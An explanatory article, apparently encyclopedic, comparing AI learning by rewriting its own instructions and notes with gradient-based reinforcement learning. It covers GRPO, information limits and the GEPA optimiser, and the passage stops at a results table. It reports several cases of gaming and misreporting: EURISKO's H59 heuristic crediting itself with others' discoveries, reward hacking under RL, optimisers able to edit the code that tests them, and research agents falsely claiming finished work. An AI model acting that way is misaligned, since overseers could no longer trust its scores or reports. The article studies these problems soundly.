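# Deliberate self-improvement of AI reasoning compared with gradient-based training

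## Learning by changing weights and learning by writing lessons

An AI system built on a language model can improve in two ways. Its developers can adjust the numbers inside the model, in many small steps, until it scores higher. Nearly all the training behind today's models works this way. Or the system can review its experience in words, work out what went wrong, and write a change to its own instructions, notes or program code. In *Against RL* (January 2025), Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, a company that builds AI tools for research, called this second method "System 2 learning", after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. A plainer name is "deliberate learning". It is an open question how far deliberate learning can match the adjustment of numbers, and whether it produces systems that people can more easily understand and correct.

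### Weights, context and the gradient step

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on both the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers inside its neural network, and its context, which is the text it is currently processing. The context contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any documents or notes, and whatever the model has written so far. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) make the same distinction between knowledge in "billions of opaque parameters" and knowledge in ordinary language that a person can read.

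Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, put this in one expression:

y ~ π_θ(· | x, φ)

The system draws its response y from a distribution π that depends on the weights θ, the question x and the surrounding text or code φ. Gradient-based training changes θ, while deliberate learning usually changes only φ.

A gradient step begins with a score. When a model learns to predict text, for example, the score is higher the more probability it gave to the token that really came next. Calculus then yields a slope for each weight: how fast the score would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. All the slopes together make up the gradient, and the step moves every weight a little way uphill:

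new weight = old weight + learning rate × slope

With a slope of 3 and a learning rate of 0.001, the weight increases by 0.003. The training program then computes new slopes and takes the next step. A single weight rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, so someone who compared the model before and after would find many tiny differences but nothing that looked like a lesson.

### Eight attempts, one number each

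Reinforcement learning (RL) applies gradient steps to the model's own attempts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning, tool use and result. A verifier scores each rollout. Verifiers are sources of feedback outside the model's own opinion, such as a unit test for code or an answer key for arithmetic. In the simplest arrangement, used in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards.

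The raw score is a poor guide by itself, since a success on an easy question should count for less than a success on a question the model usually gets wrong. An older method trained a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same question several times and the attempts serve as the yardstick for each other. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO "the workhorse" for improving how language models reason. Each attempt i receives an advantage:

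A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here r_i is the attempt's reward, the mean and standard deviation run over the group, and ε is a tiny constant for numerical stability.

Suppose a company's assistant answers questions from its sales database, and someone asks how much revenue online orders brought in during March. The model makes eight attempts. Two leave out refunded orders and reach the right figure. The other six include them and come out too high. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433 (dividing by eight, as Tiwari and colleagues do, rather than by seven). Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

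Every token of a rollout gets that one number, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) makes explicit. The gradient step then makes tokens with a positive number more likely and tokens with a negative number less likely. Suppose one of the two good attempts also ran an unnecessary query to count the company's customers. The tokens of that query get +1.73, just like the tokens that filtered out the refunds. If a failed attempt found the right table, chose the right month and went wrong only on refunds, every one of its tokens still gets −0.58.

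Repetition corrects this. Over thousands of groups, pointless customer counts appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects on the weights roughly cancel, while the effects of refund filters accumulate because they appear mostly in successes.

The formula also makes rare successes count for more. With one success in eight attempts, the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With four in eight, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group then adds nothing to the gradient, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026).

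GRPO also has two mechanisms that discourage large changes to the model. Once a token's probability has shifted by more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours, clipping removes any gain in the objective from shifting it further. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a frozen reference copy, though *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* notes that many implementations drop it. The steps are small in any case. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, a learning rate of one millionth and about 144,000 questions, and its 7-billion-parameter model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, which gives different parts of one attempt different advantages but requires another model to do the scoring.

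### The same eight attempts, read through

Deliberate learning can start from the same eight rollouts, but here a model reads them. Tiwari and colleagues write that in their system the weight update uses only the reward, while the text update also uses the model's reasoning, tool calls and errors. The model that does the task is called the executor. A model called the optimiser reads the results and rewrites the executor's instructions. The optimiser may be a second, stronger model or the same model in another role.

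The optimiser first writes a reflection, an analysis of why attempts succeeded or failed. In the sales case it might note that all six failures summed every row of the orders table, that both successes first dropped the rows with the status "refunded", and that no other difference between the attempts lines up with the scores. It then proposes a change, here a new line for the executor's instructions:

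> The orders table keeps refunded orders, with status "refunded". Leave them out before adding up revenue, unless the question asks for gross sales.

The exception about gross sales comes from the optimiser's prior knowledge of bookkeeping, not from the eight scores. Prior knowledge of the task lets a model draw far more from eight attempts than their scores contain, though some of what it draws may be wrong. The model can even learn from eight failures, where GRPO learns nothing, if the transcripts show the same error message each time, for example.

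The system therefore tests the proposed line by running the executor again with the line in place, and keeps it if the score goes up. Eight attempts make a weak test, though. If the true success rate is one in four, an instruction with no effect would still produce four or more successes about 11% of the time. Six or more would be much better evidence, since that would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

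The optimiser could also have written the correct March figure straight into the instructions. Those instructions would pass every retest on this question but wouldn't help with any other. Testing them on held-out tasks, which played no part in the learning, would reveal this. GEPA, the optimiser that Biddulph and Carroll use, retries each proposal on the batch that prompted it and, if the average reward has risen, evaluates it on a separate set of validation tasks.

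This version of the loop, in which the system rewrites instructions to raise a score while the weights stay fixed, is called prompt optimisation. An agent that adds a note to a file after every job but never checks whether the notes help is also learning deliberately, but it has no way to find out that a note was mistaken. When changes are tested, the decision to keep or discard them usually depends on the same sort of verifier that RL uses. If the answer key in the sales example had wrongly included refunds, both methods would have learned to include them.

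### Thinking longer, keeping a change, distilling it

Reasoning at length before answering can improve a model's answer, but it doesn't by itself make the model a deliberate learner, because the reasoning is lost when the session ends. If the assistant spends ten minutes on the March question, suspects the refunds, checks them, and gets the figure right, that reasoning exists only in the context. In April the assistant starts from the same weights and instructions, and may well make the old mistake.

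RL can make a model much better at this kind of thinking, but the model deliberates about its task, in this case sales figures, rather than about how its weights should change. The training algorithm uses the advantage to calculate the weight changes in the same way for every rollout.

Learning is deliberate when the reasoning is about past experience and leads to a change that lasts beyond the session. The written lesson about refunds, for example, is still there in April. Every later conversation starts with it, and an accountant who thinks it is wrong can delete it.

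Distillation trains this sort of behaviour into the weights. The company could have its assistant answer a few thousand questions with the refund line in its instructions, then use gradient steps to train the model to give the same answers without the line. The training answers can also come from a larger model, or from the same model after long reasoning. Distillation saves room in the context, and the executor no longer has to read and follow an instruction each time. However, nobody can then remove the lesson by deleting a sentence. Even if deliberation produced the lesson, gradient steps have stored it in the weights, so a system that distils everything it writes ends up with knowledge that is as hard to inspect as any other model's.

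### Where a written change can be kept

The simplest place to store a lesson is in the executor's instructions. The model processes them every time it runs, so a new line starts to help or do harm immediately. The instructions also take up context, so they cannot grow indefinitely.

An agent can store more in notes than fits in its context, because it can keep thousands of them elsewhere and fetch the few it needs. Biddulph and Carroll point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already rely heavily on memories, stored user preferences, and "skills", which are written guides to particular kinds of task. But the agent has to fetch the right notes, since a correct note about refunds doesn't help if a search for "March revenue" doesn't find it.

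A system can also write what it has learned as a program that predicts how its environment will behave, such as how a game board changes after a move or what a machine does when someone presses a button. Such a world model in code has an advantage over a note in English because the system can run it against recorded experience and see exactly where its predictions fail.

Finally, an optimiser can change the harness, which is the prompts, tools and code around a model that turn it into an agent. Tiwari and colleagues include tool definitions and the harness's control flow among the things an optimiser can rewrite. For the sales assistant, a change to the harness might be a query tool that leaves out refunded orders by default. If this is the executor's only tool, the filter applies even when the executor overlooks a written instruction to exclude refunds. A change to the harness can also affect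 more of the system than any note can, since the harness may contain the code that runs the tests and selects which changes to keep.

All of these are forms of legible learning, meaning that they produce text or code that people can read. Reading ten thousand lines of code that an agent wrote for itself still takes training and a good deal of time, as it would with any large program.

### Precursors in symbolic AI

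Programs that revise their own methods are much older than language models. Sussman (1973), in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, presented HACKER, which kept a library of procedures indexed by the kind of problem they solved. When no procedure fitted, HACKER wrote one, and could then generalise it and add it to the library. Asked to put block A on block B while block C sat on top of A, it ran into an error, traced it to an unmet precondition and patched its code. It had more difficulty with goals that interfered with each other. Any planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the next fails on a three-block puzzle that textbooks call the Sussman anomaly, because it has to undo its own work.

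Soar, a general architecture for AI agents that dates from the early 1980s, learns by revising its if-then rules. When the rules do not settle what to do next, Soar works through the problem step by step. A mechanism called chunking then traces which facts the result depended on and makes them the conditions of a new rule, so that next time the rule fires at once. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes this as turning deliberate reasoning into automatic rule firings. Chunking loosely resembles distillation, though the new rules remain symbolic. It draws only on the knowledge used in the reasoning, so an agent that knows little about a field can learn little about it this way. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) describes how the time spent checking whether learned rules apply can slow a system down as it learns.

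EURISKO came closest to the modern loop. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) represented the program's heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so that heuristics could rewrite heuristics. EURISKO once loosened a rule by replacing an AND with an OR, found that the new version didn't help, deleted it, and added a rule against that kind of replacement. Its designs also won the national tournament of a space-fleet wargame in 1981 and 1982.

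Yet Lenat and Brown admit in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that revising heuristics was much harder than expected. (AM was EURISKO's predecessor, which explored mathematics.) While each heuristic was written as large blocks of code, changes to that code almost always produced useless rules. Over about six years, Lenat broke the heuristics into small labelled parts, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3 and changes began to make sense. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) concluded from this work that a discovery program needs a close fit between the form of its representations and their meaning, and observed that the generation of automated super-mathematicians that AM had seemed to promise never appeared. People had to create much of that fit themselves. A language model already has much of it, at least for English and the common programming languages. When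 it rewrites a sentence or a function, the result usually still means something and is often relevant.

EURISKO had two other problems that had less to do with representation. Lenat had let the program revise its own control code so that it could improve how it worked, but every attempt ended in bugs. Also, one heuristic, H59, rose to nearly the highest possible rating before anyone understood why. Whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and would have had access to any safeguard as well, so Lenat finally set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

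## Theoretical arguments for and against deliberate learning

Stuhlmüller's essay for Elicit starts from a mismatch between how language models answer and how they learn. Early models answered at once, one token after another. Developers then got them to reason step by step first, and later trained faster models on the products of that reasoning. The training data also changed a great deal, from raw text to examples of instruction-following, human ratings, and maths and code problems with checkable answers. But the learning step hardly changed. Each piece of data still alters the weights by a fixed, simple rule, without any reasoning about what the data is evidence for. A model that had to answer hard questions in a single token would do terribly, and Stuhlmüller thinks learning without reflection has the same handicap.

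His example of the alternative is a failed product launch, in which Elicit releases a new feature and few people use it. The team asks whether it built the feature badly, whether users never wanted it, or whether the interface was confusing. It can set aside some of these explanations because it tested a prototype with users beforehand. If performance dropped between testing and production, the team asks what caused the drop and how to plan differently next time. The team can learn a lot from one failure, including which conclusions not to draw. With RL, the launch would have received a low score, and every decision that led to it would have become slightly less likely, including the sensible decision to test a prototype.

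This waste of data matters little for programming puzzles, where a computer can generate as many attempts as needed, but much more when each lesson needs evidence from the real world. Stuhlmüller worries that feedback about human values, and about what it means to accept correction, is similarly hard to get, though he allows that simulations may become good enough to provide it.

He also argues that RL tends to make models less transparent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained to reason using RL, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed several languages. He expects this to get worse because a reward for correct final answers doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is readable. His main objection is that RL searches blindly for whatever scores well, which by default leads to reward hacking. He writes that the result could be catastrophic if this search produced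 a strong planner.

It's less obvious that deliberate learning would do better here. EURISKO's rules were all explicit, yet one of them, H59, still got itself credited with other rules' discoveries. A model that reasons about its score may also find an exploit sooner than blind search would. Any advantage would have to come from someone reading the exploit in the instructions and removing it. Researchers have since tested this by planting loopholes in the reward.

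Stuhlmüller calls the deliberate counterpart of training a "puzzle" and doesn't claim to have a finished method. He thinks a solution must turn more computing power into better answers and leave room for discoveries like Move 37, the AlphaGo move that surprised Go experts in 2016. In his view, it will be much harder to build if all the system's knowledge is stored in opaque matrices. His best guess is to keep the language model fixed while the system around it learns, and to distil the results into faster models later. He expects RL to have many successes in the meantime.

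### How much a reward can teach

The complaint about data can be put into numbers. A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin, and an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. In the sales example, where the assistant succeeds a quarter of the time, a success carries 2 bits and a failure about 0.415. The average is

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 ≈ 0.81 bits

so eight attempts yield at most about 6.5 bits. At a success rate of 50% each result carries a full bit. At 1% or 99% it carries only 0.08, because the outcome is almost never a surprise.

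*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a longer attempt or a larger model doesn't increase how much information about rewards a policy gradient method can get from each episode. Policy gradients are the family of RL methods that includes GRPO. Each update multiplies a direction, the change to the weights that would make the attempt more likely, by an advantage. The model produces the attempt before anything scores it, so given the model's history, the direction contains no information about what the scorer rewards. All of that information has to come through the advantage, and a number that can take B different values carries at most log₂ B bits. Pass/fail rewards therefore provide roughly one bit per episode.

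On this estimate, one of their own training runs, with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each, absorbed at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits. If RL teaches so little, it shouldn't need many adjustable numbers. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Training the smallest add-on, with about 3 million numbers, taught maths as well as training all 8 billion weights. *TinyLoRA*, from Meta's research lab FAIR, trained only 13 numbers and reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But the model was Qwen2.5, which Schulman and colleagues had avoided for their own GSM8K runs. Its developers had already trained it on data that improves maths, so RL may have had little left to add.

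Schulman and colleagues estimate that typical training text carries around one bit per token, given what a model can already predict. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts it at about three for most of pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. A 100-token error log might therefore carry 100 to 300 bits, compared with 0.81 for the pass/fail result. The gap widens as tasks get longer. Ord estimates that RL yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on long reasoning, and less than one per million on long agent tasks.

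These figures are upper limits, and a high limit isn't worth much if most of the bits are irrelevant to the task. Much of an error log consists of timestamps and file paths. Ord makes the same point about the exact wording of hasty internet comments, whereas success or failure is nearly always relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from two facts that counting bits alone would predict wrongly: RL often produces strong gains within ten steps, and a model improves less when developers instead train it to imitate its own successful attempts, even though this supplies a signal at every token. The essay's explanation is that RL's few bits all concern success, while most of the bits in token prediction concern incidental wording. A few relevant bits are enough when the model is already close to being able to do the task, but they would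 never be enough to teach it English.

Reflection helps only if the optimiser picks out the few bits in the transcripts that identify refunded orders as the problem from the hundreds that don't matter, however long the log is. The arithmetic makes it plausible that deliberate learning needs fewer attempts, but only head-to-head trials can show how many fewer. The arithmetic also doesn't count against gradient-based training in general. Schulman and colleagues note that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients. RL that also trains the model to predict what it will observe could extract much more from each episode.

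### How much a prompt can hold

Deliberate learning is also limited by how much information a prompt can hold. A prompt of 2,000 tokens, for example, is too short to contain a language or a medical education. With a vocabulary of about 150,000, each token carries at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so the whole prompt holds at most about 34,000 bits. Readable English holds far less, perhaps 2,000 to 6,000 bits at one to three bits per token. Thinking Machines cites evidence that neural networks can store about two bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights could therefore store about 16 billion bits, over 400,000 times the prompt's maximum.

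But 34,000 bits is as much information as RL gets from about 42,000 pass/fail results at a 25% success rate, so the size of the prompt doesn't limit a learning run of a few thousand attempts. It could limit the 320,000-bit maths run if the model learned something new from every one of those bits.

Capacity also differs from useful information, since a prompt full of random characters would reach the ceiling and help with nothing. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give an exact accounting that covers both context and weights. They measure a memory by how much more probable it makes the right answer, where one bit means a doubling. On average,

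gain = information stored about the question + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair corrects general expectations, such as that answers should be in euros. A context can do this even if it contains no information about the particular question. Decoding loss is the information in its memory that the model fails to extract. When this loss is large, adding material can make predictions worse. Chlon and Huang used a network to predict the shape of a chair at one small feature from scattered measurements. With 300 general points, encoding the true shape took 4.99 bits per location. Adding one patch of points that covered the feature cut this to 0.05 bits, while adding eight patches from elsewhere on the chair raised it to 9.06.

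The refund instruction is at the favourable end of this range. It's only about 30 tokens long, yet it can correct the answers to every revenue question, because the executor can already identify refunds and filter a table. The instruction only has to select that behaviour. The same instruction would contain just as many bits but have no effect on a model whose training included no database queries.

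### Reading a prompt as a weight update

Some theoretical work suggests that learning from context and learning by updating weights are less different than they appear. In-context learning occurs when a model sees a few worked examples in its prompt and then handles a new case correctly. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that the model is in effect doing gradient descent as it reads.

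For example, suppose the rule is y = wx, the true w is 2, and the training examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). Gradient descent starts at w = 0. The two examples contribute updates of 1 × 2 = 2 and 2 × 4 = 8, which average 5. With a learning rate of 0.4, one step moves w to 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, combines information from different tokens with an operation called attention. Attention can reach the same prediction without calculating w. It compares the new input with each example, here by multiplying them, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. It then weights the examples' answers by these results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24, or 15 on average. Multiplying this by the same 0.4 gives 6 again. The two calculations agree for any set of examples because they multiply and add the same numbers in a different order.

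Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer can perform one gradient step on problems of this kind. They then trained such layers on random regression tasks, and the trained weights matched their construction. However, they had removed the softmax, a standard component of attention that turns comparisons into proportions, and they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what happens in full models.

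Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that gradient descent explains in-context learning in real language models. Those models learn from ordinary text, whereas the models in the earlier experiments were trained on the same type of task they were tested on. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the proposed construction for implementing gradient descent would also need over 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. A gradient step averaged over eight examples doesn't depend on their order, but shuffling eight examples in LLaMA's prompt changes its predictions. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for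 In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that even in the simple case of linear regression, transformers learn a faster method that also uses the curvature of the error.

A later result is more general but says less about learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, look at what the context does to the layer that follows attention. Let a be the output of attention without the context, δ the change that the context makes to it, and W the next layer's weights. Then adding

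ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W has exactly the same effect as the context did, since (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend this to every position in the text and to later layers, with tests on simple regression. One can also write the sequence of implicit updates, token by token, as gradient descent. But Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that this form is a consequence of algebra, because any series of additive changes can be written that way.

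Very little of this affects the practical difference between the two kinds of learning. The implicit update is different for each token the model processes, the computer never calculates it, and it disappears with the context. The refund instruction is still a line of text that people can delete, whichever equation describes how the model processes it.

### The same facts in context and in the weights

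Models often draw different conclusions from a fact depending on whether they read it in context or were trained on it, which is evidence against treating reading as equivalent to training. For example, a model fine-tuned (trained further by gradient steps) on "B's mother is A" typically cannot answer "Who is A's son?", though it answers easily when the sentence is in its context.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied this using invented facts that could not have appeared in the model's earlier training. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either as fine-tuning data or as context. After fine-tuning on text that went from fictional celebrities' names to their descriptions, the model scored near zero at choosing the name that matched a description. It kept choosing names that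 had been correct answers during training. With the whole dataset in context, its score was almost perfect. The model also did much better with context than with fine-tuning on syllogisms with premises such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon."

The advantage shrank on a richer dataset of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for all of them. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals there, probably because related facts in the training data supported the same conclusion. When the only fact available about a category was its parent category, context barely helped.

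Lampinen and colleagues' most useful finding for deliberate learning is that a model can improve its fine-tuning data by reasoning about it first. They had a model read the training documents in context and write out what followed from them, including reversals and links between documents. Fine-tuning on the documents plus these inferences matched learning from context, and often beat it. The weights could therefore store the conclusions, but gradient steps on the original sentences had not produced them. The Princeton psychologist Lombrozo calls this kind of process "learning by thinking", as when a scientist learns from a thought experiment without making a new observation. The finding supports reasoning about experience before storing it more strongly than it supports storing the result as text.

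The study used one family of models and mostly nonsense words. The statements it supplied were true, but an agent's notes about its own failures may be wrong, and a model that draws more conclusions from what it reads will also draw more from a mistaken note.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, using invented formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a grammar. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 sample strings with no explanation, then tested whether the models assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to near-misses. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, and the two performed equally well on other languages. In-context learning also varied far more between models and depended on which symbols the language used.

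The two studies are fairly compatible. Lampinen's facts are statements whose consequences a model can work out when the statements are in its context. Ghosh's strings have no meaning, and the models had to learn a pattern from many examples. But one of these languages has a complete grammar of 21 short rules, and the models that learned from context only read the samples. A deliberate learner would try to work out the rules and write them down, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

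### The bitter lesson

The best-known objection to deliberate learning is computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Policy gradients are a good example of such a general method. They are crude, but they keep improving as developers run more attempts.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* restates the lesson in terms of bias and variance, which makes the threat to deliberate learning clearer. More data averages out variance, which is random error, but not bias, which is error in a consistent direction. The noise in pass/fail rewards therefore cancels over thousands of attempts, whereas a written explanation is far less noisy but may be biased. An optimiser inclined to blame refunds for every wrong total can read another thousand transcripts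 and still blame refunds. The example of the failed product launch has the same weakness. Analysing one case is efficient if the team gets the analysis right, but Stuhlmüller doesn't say how the team would find out that it was wrong.

The natural reply is that a deliberate learner can test its changes. It can use additional computing power for longer analysis, more proposed changes and larger tests of each, and a mistaken lesson will fail a fair test however convincing it sounded. This would satisfy Stuhlmüller's first condition, provided scores keep rising as the system uses more computing power. Testing also partly satisfies the second, because a change can pass a test even if nobody expected it to work. However, testing can't help with an idea that never occurs to the optimiser. RL also depends on chance, since it can only reinforce what the model happens to try, but random variation sometimes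 produces behaviour that no one would have thought to propose.

Elicit itself has had to compromise on how much fixed structure to use. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Stuhlmüller describes asking several research agents to analyse about 100 papers and then asking how many they had analysed. They typically admitted that they had not done it. Elicit's agents therefore write their plans in a small programming language, and software carries out every step as written. His co-founder Jungwon Byun says the company is always trying to give its system enough fixed structure to be trusted at scale, but not so much that it runs into the bitter lesson.

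### Skills that are hard to put into words

A second objection is that much of a skilled person's knowledge doesn't take the form of advice. An experienced programmer often senses which file contains a bug before being able to say why. Gradient training can store this kind of skill as thousands of slight shifts in probability. An optimiser that tried to write it down would probably produce something like "check the most likely file first", which is correct but gives no way to identify that file.

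However, a deliberate learner can store worked examples instead of rules, or write a program for a procedure that would be tedious to describe in text.

The low information content of RL doesn't show that a short instruction could teach the same skills. If each of *TinyLoRA*'s 13 numbers takes 16 bits, the entire lesson is 208 bits long, about as much as 12 or 13 tokens can hold. But the 13 numbers shift the network's weights directly, and there may be no sentence that makes the model behave the same way. There may also be no setting of those numbers that has the effect of the refund instruction, so comparing sizes can't settle which skills each method can reach.

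### Dependence on a reasoner that gradient descent built

Finally, deliberate learning requires a system that can already deliberate. In the sales example, the optimiser's prior knowledge of English, databases and bookkeeping came from gradient descent. The ability to learn from context does too. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, training produced the layer that then learned from examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds that the procedure a model uses to learn from context depends on the data it was trained on. That procedure may work poorly on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

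As an argument about capability, this shows only that deliberate learning isn't sufficient on its own. RL on language models also depends on pretraining, because it fails unless the pretrained model already succeeds sometimes. Stuhlmüller accepts starting from a pretrained model. He wants to get from imitation of human text to strong planning with as little blind selection as possible.

The safety argument is weakened more, because a model that RL has taught to exploit weak tests may do the same as an optimiser and write instructions that exploit them. Stuhlmüller's route avoids this only if the reasoner becomes good at reasoning without much RL, but developers have mostly relied on RL. Ord attributes the dramatic improvements in reasoning of OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 to large amounts of it, and a company that wants a capable optimiser today will usually choose a model trained this way.

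## Head-to-head trials of rewritten instructions and reinforcement learning

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit, so a model that reads its own transcripts should need fewer attempts than RL. Researchers have tested this mainly with prompt optimisation, because they can run it and RL on the same model and tasks. In the best-known trial, rewritten instructions beat RL on five of six tasks. Later trials showed that RL can end up ahead if it runs for much longer, and that on some tasks it is hard to find any wording that helps.

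### From scoring prompts to diagnosing failures

The first prompt optimisers worked by trial and error. APE, from 2022, had a language model write candidate instructions, scored each one and kept the best. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) points out that APE had no way to diagnose why one instruction beat another. OPRO (2023) put earlier instructions and their scores into the model's context so that the model could find patterns in what had worked.

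TextGrad (2024) added written criticism. A model comments on the final output, and TextGrad passes the comments back through the steps that produced it, until each step has a note on what to change. The name is an analogy, since TextGrad calculates no gradients. Vassilyev and colleagues note that a written diagnosis can be wrong, vague or contradictory in ways that a real gradient cannot. MIPROv2 (2024) proposes several instructions and several sets of worked examples for each prompt, then uses a statistical model of past scores to choose which combinations to try next.

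Vassilyev and colleagues argue that early prompt optimisers mostly searched for phrases that would get a model to use what it already knew, because models were poor at following instructions. Today's models follow instructions well enough that a prompt can teach them a strategy worked out from experience.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) combines written diagnosis with an evolutionary search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed it for programs that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. One of their programs answers questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires information from several Wikipedia articles. The program searches once, summarises the results, writes a second query for whatever is missing, and then answers.

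The developer supplies the program with simple starting prompts, some tasks, a scoring function and a limit on rollouts. GEPA sets aside part of the tasks for validation, scores the starting program on them and places it in a pool of candidates. It then repeats these steps until the rollouts run out:

1. Choose a candidate from the pool, and one of its prompts to work on, taking the prompts in turn.
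2. Run the candidate on a minibatch of three training tasks. Record the reasoning and tool calls, and collect a score and written feedback on each task, such as a compiler error or a list of articles that the search missed.
3. Give all this to the optimiser, which works out how the prompt contributed to the results and writes a new version. Its standing instructions ask it to include facts specific to the task, because the executor may not have them later, and any strategy that should work more widely.
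4. Run the changed program on the same three tasks, and discard it unless the average score has risen.
5. Run a surviving program on every validation task, record its score on each, and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation tasks.

The local test in step 4 is weak. If every result were a coin toss and the rewrite made no difference, the new average would still beat the old one about 34% of the time. The test is useful because comparing two prompts on a minibatch takes only six rollouts, while a full validation on HotpotQA takes 300. GEPA's whole budget for that dataset is 6,871 rollouts, enough for at most 22 full validations, so GEPA makes fewer and larger changes than RL does.

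GEPA also uses the validation scores to choose which candidate to develop next. For each validation task, it lists the candidates with the best score so far. It drops any candidate if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It then picks at random from the rest, with odds proportional to the number of tasks on which each has the best score. GEPA doesn't always choose the candidate with the best average because the optimiser then tends to get stuck refining a single idea.

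Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these scores:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C ties with A on task 1, but A also solves tasks 2 and 3, so A dominates C and GEPA drops C. B has the same average as C, 0.25, but GEPA keeps B because it solves task 4, which A fails. A has the best score on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA develops A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. An optimiser that always chose the best average would never return to B and would lose whatever B's instructions had got right about task 4.

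Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives on four tasks, leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. The rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always developing the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

GEPA can also merge two candidates that descend from the same ancestor but have improvements in different prompts. If one has a better query writer and the other a better summariser, the merged program includes both. With GPT-4.1 mini as the executor, merging raised the average score over six tasks from 65.2 to 66.4. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, it lowered the average from 54.9 to 52.4, mostly because the score on one task fell by ten points. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of the merges, which they had not adjusted for the smaller model.

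The finished prompts contain a lot of practical advice. For the second HotpotQA search, the starting prompt named only the inputs (the question and a summary of the first search) and the output (a query). GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini adds that the first search already used the original question and that the new query should not rephrase it. It instructs the model to look in the summary for a related subject, often a broader one, that could supply the missing fact. In one of its examples, the question asks for the population of a region but the first article covers only a small parish, so the next query should name the region.

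### The trial against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The same model wrote the new prompts for GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task. The table gives percentage scores on held-out tasks for GEPA without merging.

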